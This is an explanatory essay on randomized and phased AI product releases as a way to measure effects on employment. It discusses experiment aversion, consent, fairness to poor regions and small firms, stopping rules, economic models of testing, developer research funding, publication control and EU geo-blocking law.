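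In one story, a hospital director wants doctors to remember safety steps that prevent infections. On a five-point scale of appropriateness, participants rated printing the steps on doctors' badges at 3.93 and putting them on posters at 4.35, but they rated an experiment comparing the two at only 2.74. None of the stories mentioned consent. Yet in the four experiments where the researchers coded participants' comments, 18% of those who read about a test complained about a lack of consent or notice, compared with fewer than 1% of those who read about a single policy.

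The gap was smaller outside medicine. The table gives the share of participants who called each decision inappropriate.

| Scenario | Policy A | Policy B | Test of A against B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retirement plans | 19% | 19% | 37% |
| Teachers' well-being | 12% | 28% | 32% |
| Self-driving cars | 12% | 19% | 28% |
| Genetic testing | 16% | 9% | 21% |
| Basic income | 21% | 19% | 22% |

Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, reply that such figures can arise even if nobody dislikes experiments. Suppose 30% of diners can't eat dairy and another 30% are allergic to peanuts. Then 30% will object to a dairy dessert and 30% to a peanut one, but 60% will object to an experiment that serves one or the other at random. In every row of the table, the share objecting to the test is no larger than the other two shares combined, so this could explain much of the opposition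 to testing.

Dietvorst and colleagues therefore compared the test with each person's less favoured policy. Meyer and colleagues' participants had each rated only one decision, so Dietvorst and colleagues paired ratings from different people, using a correlation they had estimated from 99 new participants. Across seven scenarios, the average rating was 3.48 for the tests and 3.44 for the less favoured policies. Dietvorst and colleagues didn't rerun the hospital scenario because only its test version shows a director leaving out a potentially life-saving reminder for no stated reason. In their own six studies of corporate experiments, reported in *Critical Condition*, people accepted an experiment whenever they accepted every policy in it, even if it involved deception and no consent.

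In *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) asked each of 1,955 participants to rate two policies and a test comparing them. In four of five scenarios, participants on average rated the test below the policy they liked least, and 24% objected to the test but to neither policy. So some people do dislike experiments as such, but 37% ranked the test as the best option, while 44% ranked it worst.

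It isn't clear how general experiment aversion is. Aarhus University's *Researchers dismantle research bomb* describes a replication project in which the aversion appeared when researchers copied an original study exactly, but not when they changed the wording and setup. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) reply in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* that the replicators changed many things at once, so nobody can tell which change mattered.

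People are also more willing to choose an experiment than to call it the most moral option. *Revealed preferences for policy experiments* (Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse, 2025) asked Germans how a real programme should encourage 200 low-income households to replace old refrigerators. Only 39% of those judging a hypothetical version considered an experiment the most moral option, but 72% of the 500 people whose vote could decide the matter chose one, as did 67% of 75 officials and practitioners. Participants could later earn money by predicting the results, which gave them a personal reason to want an experiment. But *Who's Afraid of Policy Experiments?* (Dur, Non and colleagues, 2024), a representative survey of 2,114 Dutch people, also found majority approval for experiments on five of six policies. About a third worried about unequal treatment, and about a third about missing consent.

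None of these studies measured how people would feel about waiting for an AI tool while a competitor used it. The safest lesson for a company planning a staggered release, from *Critical Condition*, is that a fair lottery won't make people accept a policy they would reject without one, such as fining staff who don't use a chatbot.

### What Facebook's users agreed to

In 2014, Facebook and academic researchers published an experiment on whether emotions spread through social media. According to Nautilus' *Our Aversion to A/B Testing on Humans Is Dangerous*, they randomly assigned 700,000 users to see slightly more positive posts, slightly more negative posts, or an unchanged feed for a week. Users who saw sadder posts wrote slightly sadder ones. The public was furious. In Esade's *Why do people hate corporate experiments?*, Simonsohn argues that people disliked the sad posts, not the experiment,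 and would have objected more if Facebook had shown sad posts to everybody.

That may be true, but it doesn't answer the complaint about consent. The researchers treated users' acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent, and the journal later published an expression of concern about this practice. Companies still rely on this kind of consent. In *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025), a social media platform changed its algorithm for 1% of its users, who had agreed to such tests in the terms and conditions but didn't know they were taking part. This helped the researcher, because people who know they are being studied may behave differently.

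Under the Ottawa Statement, someone with legitimate authority may permit an organization to join a trial, but can't consent on behalf of its members. In a workplace rollout, this means an employer's agreement doesn't replace its workers' consent. Researchers need the consent of professionals who take part, and an ethics committee can waive it only if the study wouldn't be feasible otherwise and poses no more than minimal risk. Committees should take special care with people whose place in a hierarchy makes it hard to refuse. Health researchers often neglect workers' consent. Of the 145 stepped-wedge trials with a statement about consent, only 32 mentioned the consent of health workers.

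Employers often change their staff's software without asking, so randomizing start dates alone adds little that needs workers' consent. Interviews, personal usage logs and links to pay records do need it. An outside organization should ask for that consent, never tell managers who refused, and keep individual results out of performance reviews.

Making the whole study voluntary can distort its results. For *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025), a public body invited all its staff to a trial and mostly let them choose between a document task and a data task. Many data professionals chose the data task, which may explain why its control group scored so well without AI. Letting people opt out only of the extra data collection avoids much of this problem.

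Consent can't protect everyone whom a rollout affects. The Ottawa Statement defines research participants as people whom a study treats, whose environment it directly manipulates, or from whom researchers collect data. A graduate whom a firm would have hired if the firm hadn't received a coding assistant doesn't fit this definition. No one could ask for the graduate's consent anyway, because the firm doesn't know whom it would have hired.

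### Where research-ethics rules bind companies

In the United States, the Common Rule, the main set of rules for research on people, covers studies that a participating federal agency conducts or funds. Many universities hold all their researchers to similar standards. The rule usually doesn't cover a company that funds a study of its own chatbot. It also doesn't cover some hospital projects, because hospitals classify them as quality improvement instead of research. Drug and medical device trials have separate rules that also apply to companies, and Maryland extends the federal protections to all research on people in the state.

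Involving academic researchers doesn't guarantee ethics review or informed consent. Cornell decided that the Facebook study didn't need its review because Facebook had already collected the data. *Behavioral nudges in social media ads* tested vaccination messages with Meta's own testing tool, and the university's ethics board approved the study without informed consent because the researchers saw only totals. An economist who analyses anonymous records from a vendor's rollout could well get approval without informed consent too.

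Europe's data protection law governs what companies do with personal data, whether or not they call a project research, but it doesn't cover who gets a product first. In Germany, works councils elected by employees also have a say over software that can monitor staff.

Joag and colleagues argue that any phased trial meant to produce evidence for use elsewhere is research, whatever its organizers call it, and that the organizers should register it and submit it for ethics review. That standard would cover a holdout meant to inform labour policy but not a vendor's internal test of two button designs.

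### When the late group is a poor region or a small firm

Waiting harms some people more than others. In the earlier marketing example, firms without the tool lost ten of their hundred customers to firms that had it. A large chain could survive that for six months, but a small shop might not. The study would then delay a gain for some firms and also help determine which firms lose business. A vendor can avoid this by giving direct competitors in a local market the same start date.

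Random selection can burden poor regions by making most of them wait. If a company draws 10 of 20 regions to go first, and five of the 20 are poor, there is a 15% chance that at least four of the five will have to wait. Drawing lots separately among the poor regions, so that two or three of them always go first, removes that risk.

Officials may prefer to choose which places go first. In a mental health programme in India that Joag and colleagues also describe, officials and community leaders chose the first cluster of villages, and researchers randomized the rest. This is a reasonable way to put the neediest region first, as long as the researchers leave it out of the randomized comparison, but it could also let politicians favour their own district. In the Guatemalan trial, the investigators instead alternated between two regions to make the order seem fair.

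Prost and colleagues also warn that poor places can become sites for badly justified experiments when the money would do more good if spent on services. An AI company that tests a product in a poor region should therefore plan to sell or provide it there afterwards, at a price local firms can afford.

### Shorter waits, compensation and stopping rules

The simplest remedy is a shorter delay, but a study that is too short or too small to detect an effect makes people wait without producing useful evidence. A company that wants to study hiring but can't justify delaying access for a year should randomize encouragement to use the AI instead of access to it.

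Compensating firms for waiting can help if it doesn't distort the result. Firms might spend cash paid during the wait on new staff. Offering a free month of access for every month of waiting, starting only once access begins, doesn't change a firm's budget during the comparison, although the firm may put off buying a rival tool. Firms in the late group also lose less by waiting if they are kept one release behind instead of without the product.

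A stopping rule sets in advance what result will end the wait. If the product clearly helps, the late group should get it early. If it does harm, the company can stop the release before the late group is exposed, which Prost and colleagues mention as a possible advantage of phased trials. Both require analysing the data during the study, and repeated checks make false alarms more likely. If a product has no effect, five evenly spaced checks at the usual 5% level have about a 14% chance of wrongly showing one. Requiring a p-value below about 0.016 at each check brings the overall risk back to 5%.

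The rule for ending the study also has to specify which outcome it uses. Output usually responds before hiring does, so a rule that ends the study once output rises would stop most studies of jobs too soon. If doubt about jobs justifies the delay, evidence on jobs should end it. The rule should also include a maximum wait and a separate trigger for serious harm, such as a jump in closures among waiting firms. *Beyond ATE* (2025) describes algorithms that gradually move people to whichever option looks better, which reduces losses during a trial. They suit outcomes that can be measured within days, but a company can't move firms in March based on hiring figures it won't see until December.

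The people who apply these rules shouldn't work for the company. An outside committee could include a statistician, an ethicist and representatives of workers and small firms, with access to the interim data and the power to end the wait for access. It could also consider the graduates and competitors who never agreed to take part. Companies might benefit from this, since disappointing results seem to reduce the public's trust in those who run programmes more than its support for experiments. In *Toward an Understanding of the Political Economy of Using Field Experiments*, Americans still supported policy experiments after learning that a popular programme didn't work, but their trust in the institutions behind it fell.

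## Should developers build measurement into releases?

Even if a designed release treats everyone fairly, a developer needs a reason to run one. The argument for running one rests on five claims: (1) people would make different decisions if they had better estimates of AI's effects on jobs and pay; (2) ordinary releases don't produce those estimates; (3) deliberately varying access would produce them with tolerable drawbacks; (4) developers are the ones who can vary access; and (5) they would publish the results. The last claim is probably the weakest, because so far no one has required developers to publish.

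### Which decisions depend on the estimates

Many responses to job losses don't depend on the cause, because people who lose their jobs need an income whether AI or high interest rates were responsible. Windfall Trust, in *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions*, summarizes the policies that Anthropic proposes for different levels of unemployment. At 10%, governments would expand retraining and temporary income support, and above historical peaks they would move towards a universal basic income. Official statistics already track the unemployment rate, so a government could follow this plan without running experiments.

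Some decisions need fast counts more than causal estimates. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter Leading Economists Call for More Data on AI and Jobs* (2025) gives the example of data showing a sudden rise in demand for healthcare workers who can use AI, which would let governments redirect training programmes. Job postings would show the rise sooner than an experiment could.

When a policy takes years to work, it matters what caused the problem. If high interest rates explain the slump in junior technical hiring, the slump should fade as rates fall, and a new training system for programmers may be a waste. Raymond and Dillon's study of GitHub's contract reviews attributes 19% of the slump at large firms to Copilot under one assumption and 51% under another. A subsidy for junior programming jobs would make much more sense if the true share were 51%.

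Developers have to make such decisions too. Lehr and Restrepo (2025), in *The Price of Intelligence*, work out how AI companies with social goals should set prices. A company that values both profit and welfare should charge close to the cost of serving one more customer. A company that mainly wants a stable labour market should charge more than the profit-maximizing price in the short run, especially if its AI may displace low-income workers. A company with both goals needs to know how many workers its product displaces.

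### Ordinary releases run out of comparisons

Researchers have found good comparisons by luck, such as GitHub's review dates and Change.org's late launch in Australia. Waiting for more is not a reliable plan, because lucky comparisons rarely include enough firms or last long enough. Even the GitHub study, with thousands of firms, left the size of the effect on hiring very uncertain.

Comparison groups also shrink as AI spreads. At the software company that told its engineers to double their output, He and colleagues tried to measure what each new AI model added by testing whether developers who used AI pulled further ahead of those who didn't after each release. In the months after Anthropic released Opus 4.6, only 36 developers had a month without recorded AI use, and the estimates were imprecise. The method would also miss any improvement that reached users and non-users alike. Comparing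 all developers before and after each release is also unreliable, because it finds effects even for an invented release in August 2025.

A developer can't bring the non-users back, but it can still use a lottery to decide who gets the next model first.

### What economic models imply about testing first

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models how much a developer should test a product that benefits its users but may harm other people. The developer can sell to everyone at once, or sell to a limited group first, learn from the results, and then release the product to everyone or withdraw it.

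Suppose 1,000 households would each gain $100 a year from a product. There is a 10% chance that the product is harmful, in which case each user costs every household, and the developer, $5 a year; otherwise it is harmless. On average, each user causes about $500 of harm a year. If the product were released to everyone, society would lose about $400 per user, or $400,000 in the first year. Testing it on 20 households for a year would lose about $8,000. If the test reveals whether the product is harmful, there is a 90% chance that it can then be released to everyone, for a gain of $100,000 a year.

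The developer has different incentives. It can charge each user $100, and its expected loss from the harm is only 50 cents per user, so it sells to everyone immediately. Even if it knew the product was harmful, it would keep selling, because each sale would bring in $100 and cost it $5.

Developers can also test too much. Guerreiro and colleagues find that if a developer is worried enough to test at all, it tests on more people than is best for society, because it ignores most of the harm the test does to others.

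The paper proposes a regulator that either approves a release outright or limits the first stage to a set number of users and uses the results to decide whether to approve or withdraw the product. In the model, this achieves the best outcome even if the regulator doesn't know how risky the developer thinks the product is. A tax on realized harm doesn't, because an optimistic developer expects to pay little.

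In the model, a bigger test is assumed to be more informative, whoever takes part. But measuring effects on wages and total employment also requires access to vary between whole markets, so a regulator would have to specify the test's design as well as its size. The real example in the 2026 version of the paper is Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its Mythos model in April 2026. The release may have revealed security risks, but it couldn't isolate Mythos's effect on firms, because Anthropic vetted the partners.

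*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models how fast an economy should adopt a technology that may turn out to be disastrous. In the model, some sectors can't give up the technology once they have adopted it, so it is best to start with a few sectors and add more as the years pass without a disaster. In one example, the initial probability of a disaster is 20%, and a disaster that is coming takes 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability falls to about 8%. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%, because a more capable technology also does more damage in a disaster. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that these figures depend heavily on the assumed numbers.

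Their results support gradual adoption but not necessarily experiments, because they assume that society learns equally fast no matter how few sectors use the technology. Guerreiro and colleagues cite work by Joshua Gans that makes the opposite assumption, that people learn about harms through adoption. That assumption can justify faster adoption if adoption is reversible. It also fits effects on jobs better, since no one can measure how an AI agent changes hiring until some firms use it. A release designed for measurement gives some firms the agent quickly while others wait, so it doesn't require decades of caution.

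Acemoglu and Lensman also describe a regulatory sandbox in which low-risk sectors adopt freely and high-risk sectors have to wait. Because that order isn't random, a developer that follows it should use a lottery to decide which firms with similar risk get access first. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, argue for limits on use that change as the regulator becomes more or less optimistic about safety. A developer can also adjust limits this way by releasing in waves, using the results so far to set the size of the next wave and a lottery to choose who is in it.

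### The cost of delay and the advantage to rivals

With moderate leakage, detecting a 2% change in headcount would take about 6,400 firms, based on the earlier power calculation. Half of them, 3,200, would wait. If each would have bought 50 seats at $30 a month, a one-year wait would cost the developer $57.6 million in revenue. If a seat is worth $60 a month to the customer, the waiting firms would also lose $57.6 million in benefits, net of the price.

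Choosing by lottery which firms get access first costs almost nothing if the developer has to phase its release anyway, and giving the waiting firms the previous release preserves most of the revenue. The case for a lottery is therefore strong when the developer lacks the capacity to serve every firm at once, and weaker when it would have to withhold a finished product from the control group.

Competition is a harder problem. A firm that has to wait may buy a rival's product and never come back. The developer bears that loss alone, while its rivals can read the results for free. Several developers could agree to make the same firms wait, but competitors who agree not to sell to certain customers risk breaking competition law, so a government would have to organize the scheme, and it could also pay for the delay. In *Focus areas for The Anthropic Institute*, Anthropic (2026) asks whether AI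 companies, in partnership with governments, could control how fast AI spreads in each sector, much as central banks use interest rates to moderate inflation. If so, they could also randomize which regions or firms get AI first.

When rivals sell close substitutes, randomized encouragement is usually the better choice because every firm can still buy the product. This design requires a larger sample of firms, but large developers have many potential customers.

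Any of these designs could also end too soon. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* argues that lasting economic effects would probably take years to show up in employment data. A one-year study that finds no effect would be weak evidence against later effects, so the developer should plan from the start to keep tracking both groups, even after the control group gets access.

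### What developers do now

Employers can run experiments by randomizing tools among their staff, and governments can do so by randomizing training subsidies. But an employer's trial can't compare firms, and a subsidy can't determine who gets a new model first. A developer can do both, and it has records of when each customer started. Its control is incomplete, though, because many businesses use models through cloud providers or other companies' software, and nobody can withhold a model whose weights are public.

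No developer appears to have publicly committed to randomizing the order of a release for economic research. The closest precedent, the randomized rollout of Microsoft 365 Copilot, was a single study, not a policy for future releases.

Developers do fund outside research. OpenAI launched its Economic Research Exchange in June 2026. Each project gets $25,000, plus $7,500 a month for a research assistant or contractor, and access to approved usage data, but not conversation data, under a non-disclosure agreement (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI encourages designs that can identify causal effects. Researchers design and analyze their studies independently but have to coordinate publication with the company. Projects last two to twelve months, which is short for a study of hiring. OpenAI's first listed cohort has 14 researchers or teams, including Anders Humlum, who co-wrote the Danish study of workplace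 chatbots. The request for proposals includes no offer to vary who gets OpenAI's products first.

Anthropic now offers much larger research grants than before. It says its earlier programme gave researchers $10,000 to $50,000, plus $5,000 in Claude credits, for studies of up to six months. Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026) describes a $200 million fund that will mostly make grants of $5 million to $30 million. Grants of that size could pay for a trial with thousands of firms, and the agenda includes field experiments that randomize AI systems among firms or teams. Anthropic wants researchers to share findings publicly at key milestones. Most of the agenda concerns ways to help people adapt, such as retraining and income support, and it contains no promise about the order of Anthropic's own releases.

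According to Google's *AI and economy researchers*, each scholar in the programme gets $100,000 in unrestricted funding, computing resources and early access to frontier AI. Early access helps economists study a model, but it doesn't create two comparable groups of firms.

Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for better data on jobs lost to AI. Anthropic could supply some of that data by randomizing part of its next phased release.

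### Who decides what gets published

A developer has a reason to hide a finding that its product eliminates jobs. Suppose a tool cuts headcount by 2%, and studies estimate the effect with a standard error of 2 points. About one study in six will show no cut by chance. If developers allow only those studies to be published, the published estimates will show an average gain of about 1%, even if every study is well designed.

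GitHub provided the data for the study that found less junior hiring after firms adopted Copilot, which is some evidence that developers don't suppress every unwelcome result. But we can't tell from one published result how many others were withheld.

Under its terms, OpenAI reviews publications for accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context". Checking for privacy is reasonable, since a table could identify a customer. "Appropriate context" is vague enough that a company could use it to delay a paper or ask for changes to its conclusions. OpenAI may never do so, but readers have no way to check. A contract could limit the review to privacy and trade secrets, give the company 30 days, and let the researchers publish after that even if the company objects.

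Governments could take over the decision to publish from developers. GovAI's *Understanding AI's Labor Market Impacts* describes an AI Workforce Research Hub that the US government has directed the Department of Labor to create. If developers sent their assignment records to such a body before the results were known, it could publish the estimates even when developers disliked them.

### Selling to some Europeans first

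A developer that wants to compare countries within the European Union is constrained by the EU's 2018 geo-blocking regulation, which restricts sellers from treating customers differently because of their nationality, residence or place of business. The regulation protects consumers and businesses that buy for their own use. It covers online services such as cloud storage and web hosting, and probably most AI subscriptions, although it partly exempts services that mainly provide copyrighted works.

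The regulation doesn't require a developer to market its product in every country. But if the developer sells a subscription in France but not Germany, a German customer who orders from the French site is generally entitled to the French terms. Customers in the German control group could therefore legally buy the product, and the developer couldn't simply block them.

Several designs avoid this problem:

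- A lottery among accounts across the EU doesn't depend on where customers live.
- A release that starts in some regions of one country and sells only to customers there falls largely outside the regulation, which doesn't cover purely domestic transactions.
- Individually negotiated contracts, which are common for large firms, aren't subject to the rules on general terms of sale.
- A developer can hold training sessions in randomly chosen regions while selling the product everywhere.

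Delaying a product across the whole EU treats all EU customers alike, but it leaves researchers comparing one large region with the rest of the world.

EU competition law also forbids a dominant company to put some trading partners at a competitive disadvantage by giving them worse terms for equivalent deals. A developer with a large market share should therefore get legal advice before it gives one bank a discount or early access and makes a rival wait. The main US federal law against price discrimination covers goods, not services, but a customer's contract may still promise access to new models as soon as they are available.

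### What a credible release plan would contain

Suppose a developer is about to release an AI agent to 8,800 business customers that already use its chatbot. A credible plan would contain six things:

- A registered schedule. Before the first customer gets access, the developer files the dates, the outcomes and the rule for stopping early in a public registry. The entry for Bloom and Moore's study of AI tools for sales and support staff already lists a start date, an end date and an ethics approval number. The schedule should also specify what happens if a better model arrives halfway through.
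- Random order within strata. An outside statistician groups the firms by country, industry, size and past growth, puts direct local competitors on the same date, and draws lots within each group. Waves of 2,200 firms start in months 1, 4 and 7.
- A holdout. The last 2,200 firms keep the chatbot until the end of month 18, when the third wave has had the agent for a year. Comparing each wave with the holdout over that wave's first year is at least as precise as an evenly split trial of 6,600 firms, slightly more than the 6,400 in the earlier calculation.
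- Access logs. For every firm, including those that never sign up, the developer records the assigned date, the actual start, the first use and the model version each month.
- Linked outcomes. A statistical agency matches the assigned dates to payroll records, and a quarterly survey tracks the use of rival tools in both groups.
- Independent publication. Outside researchers analyse the data at the agency and publish the main estimate by a date set in the registry, whatever it shows. The developer can ask them to remove confidential details but can't veto the paper.
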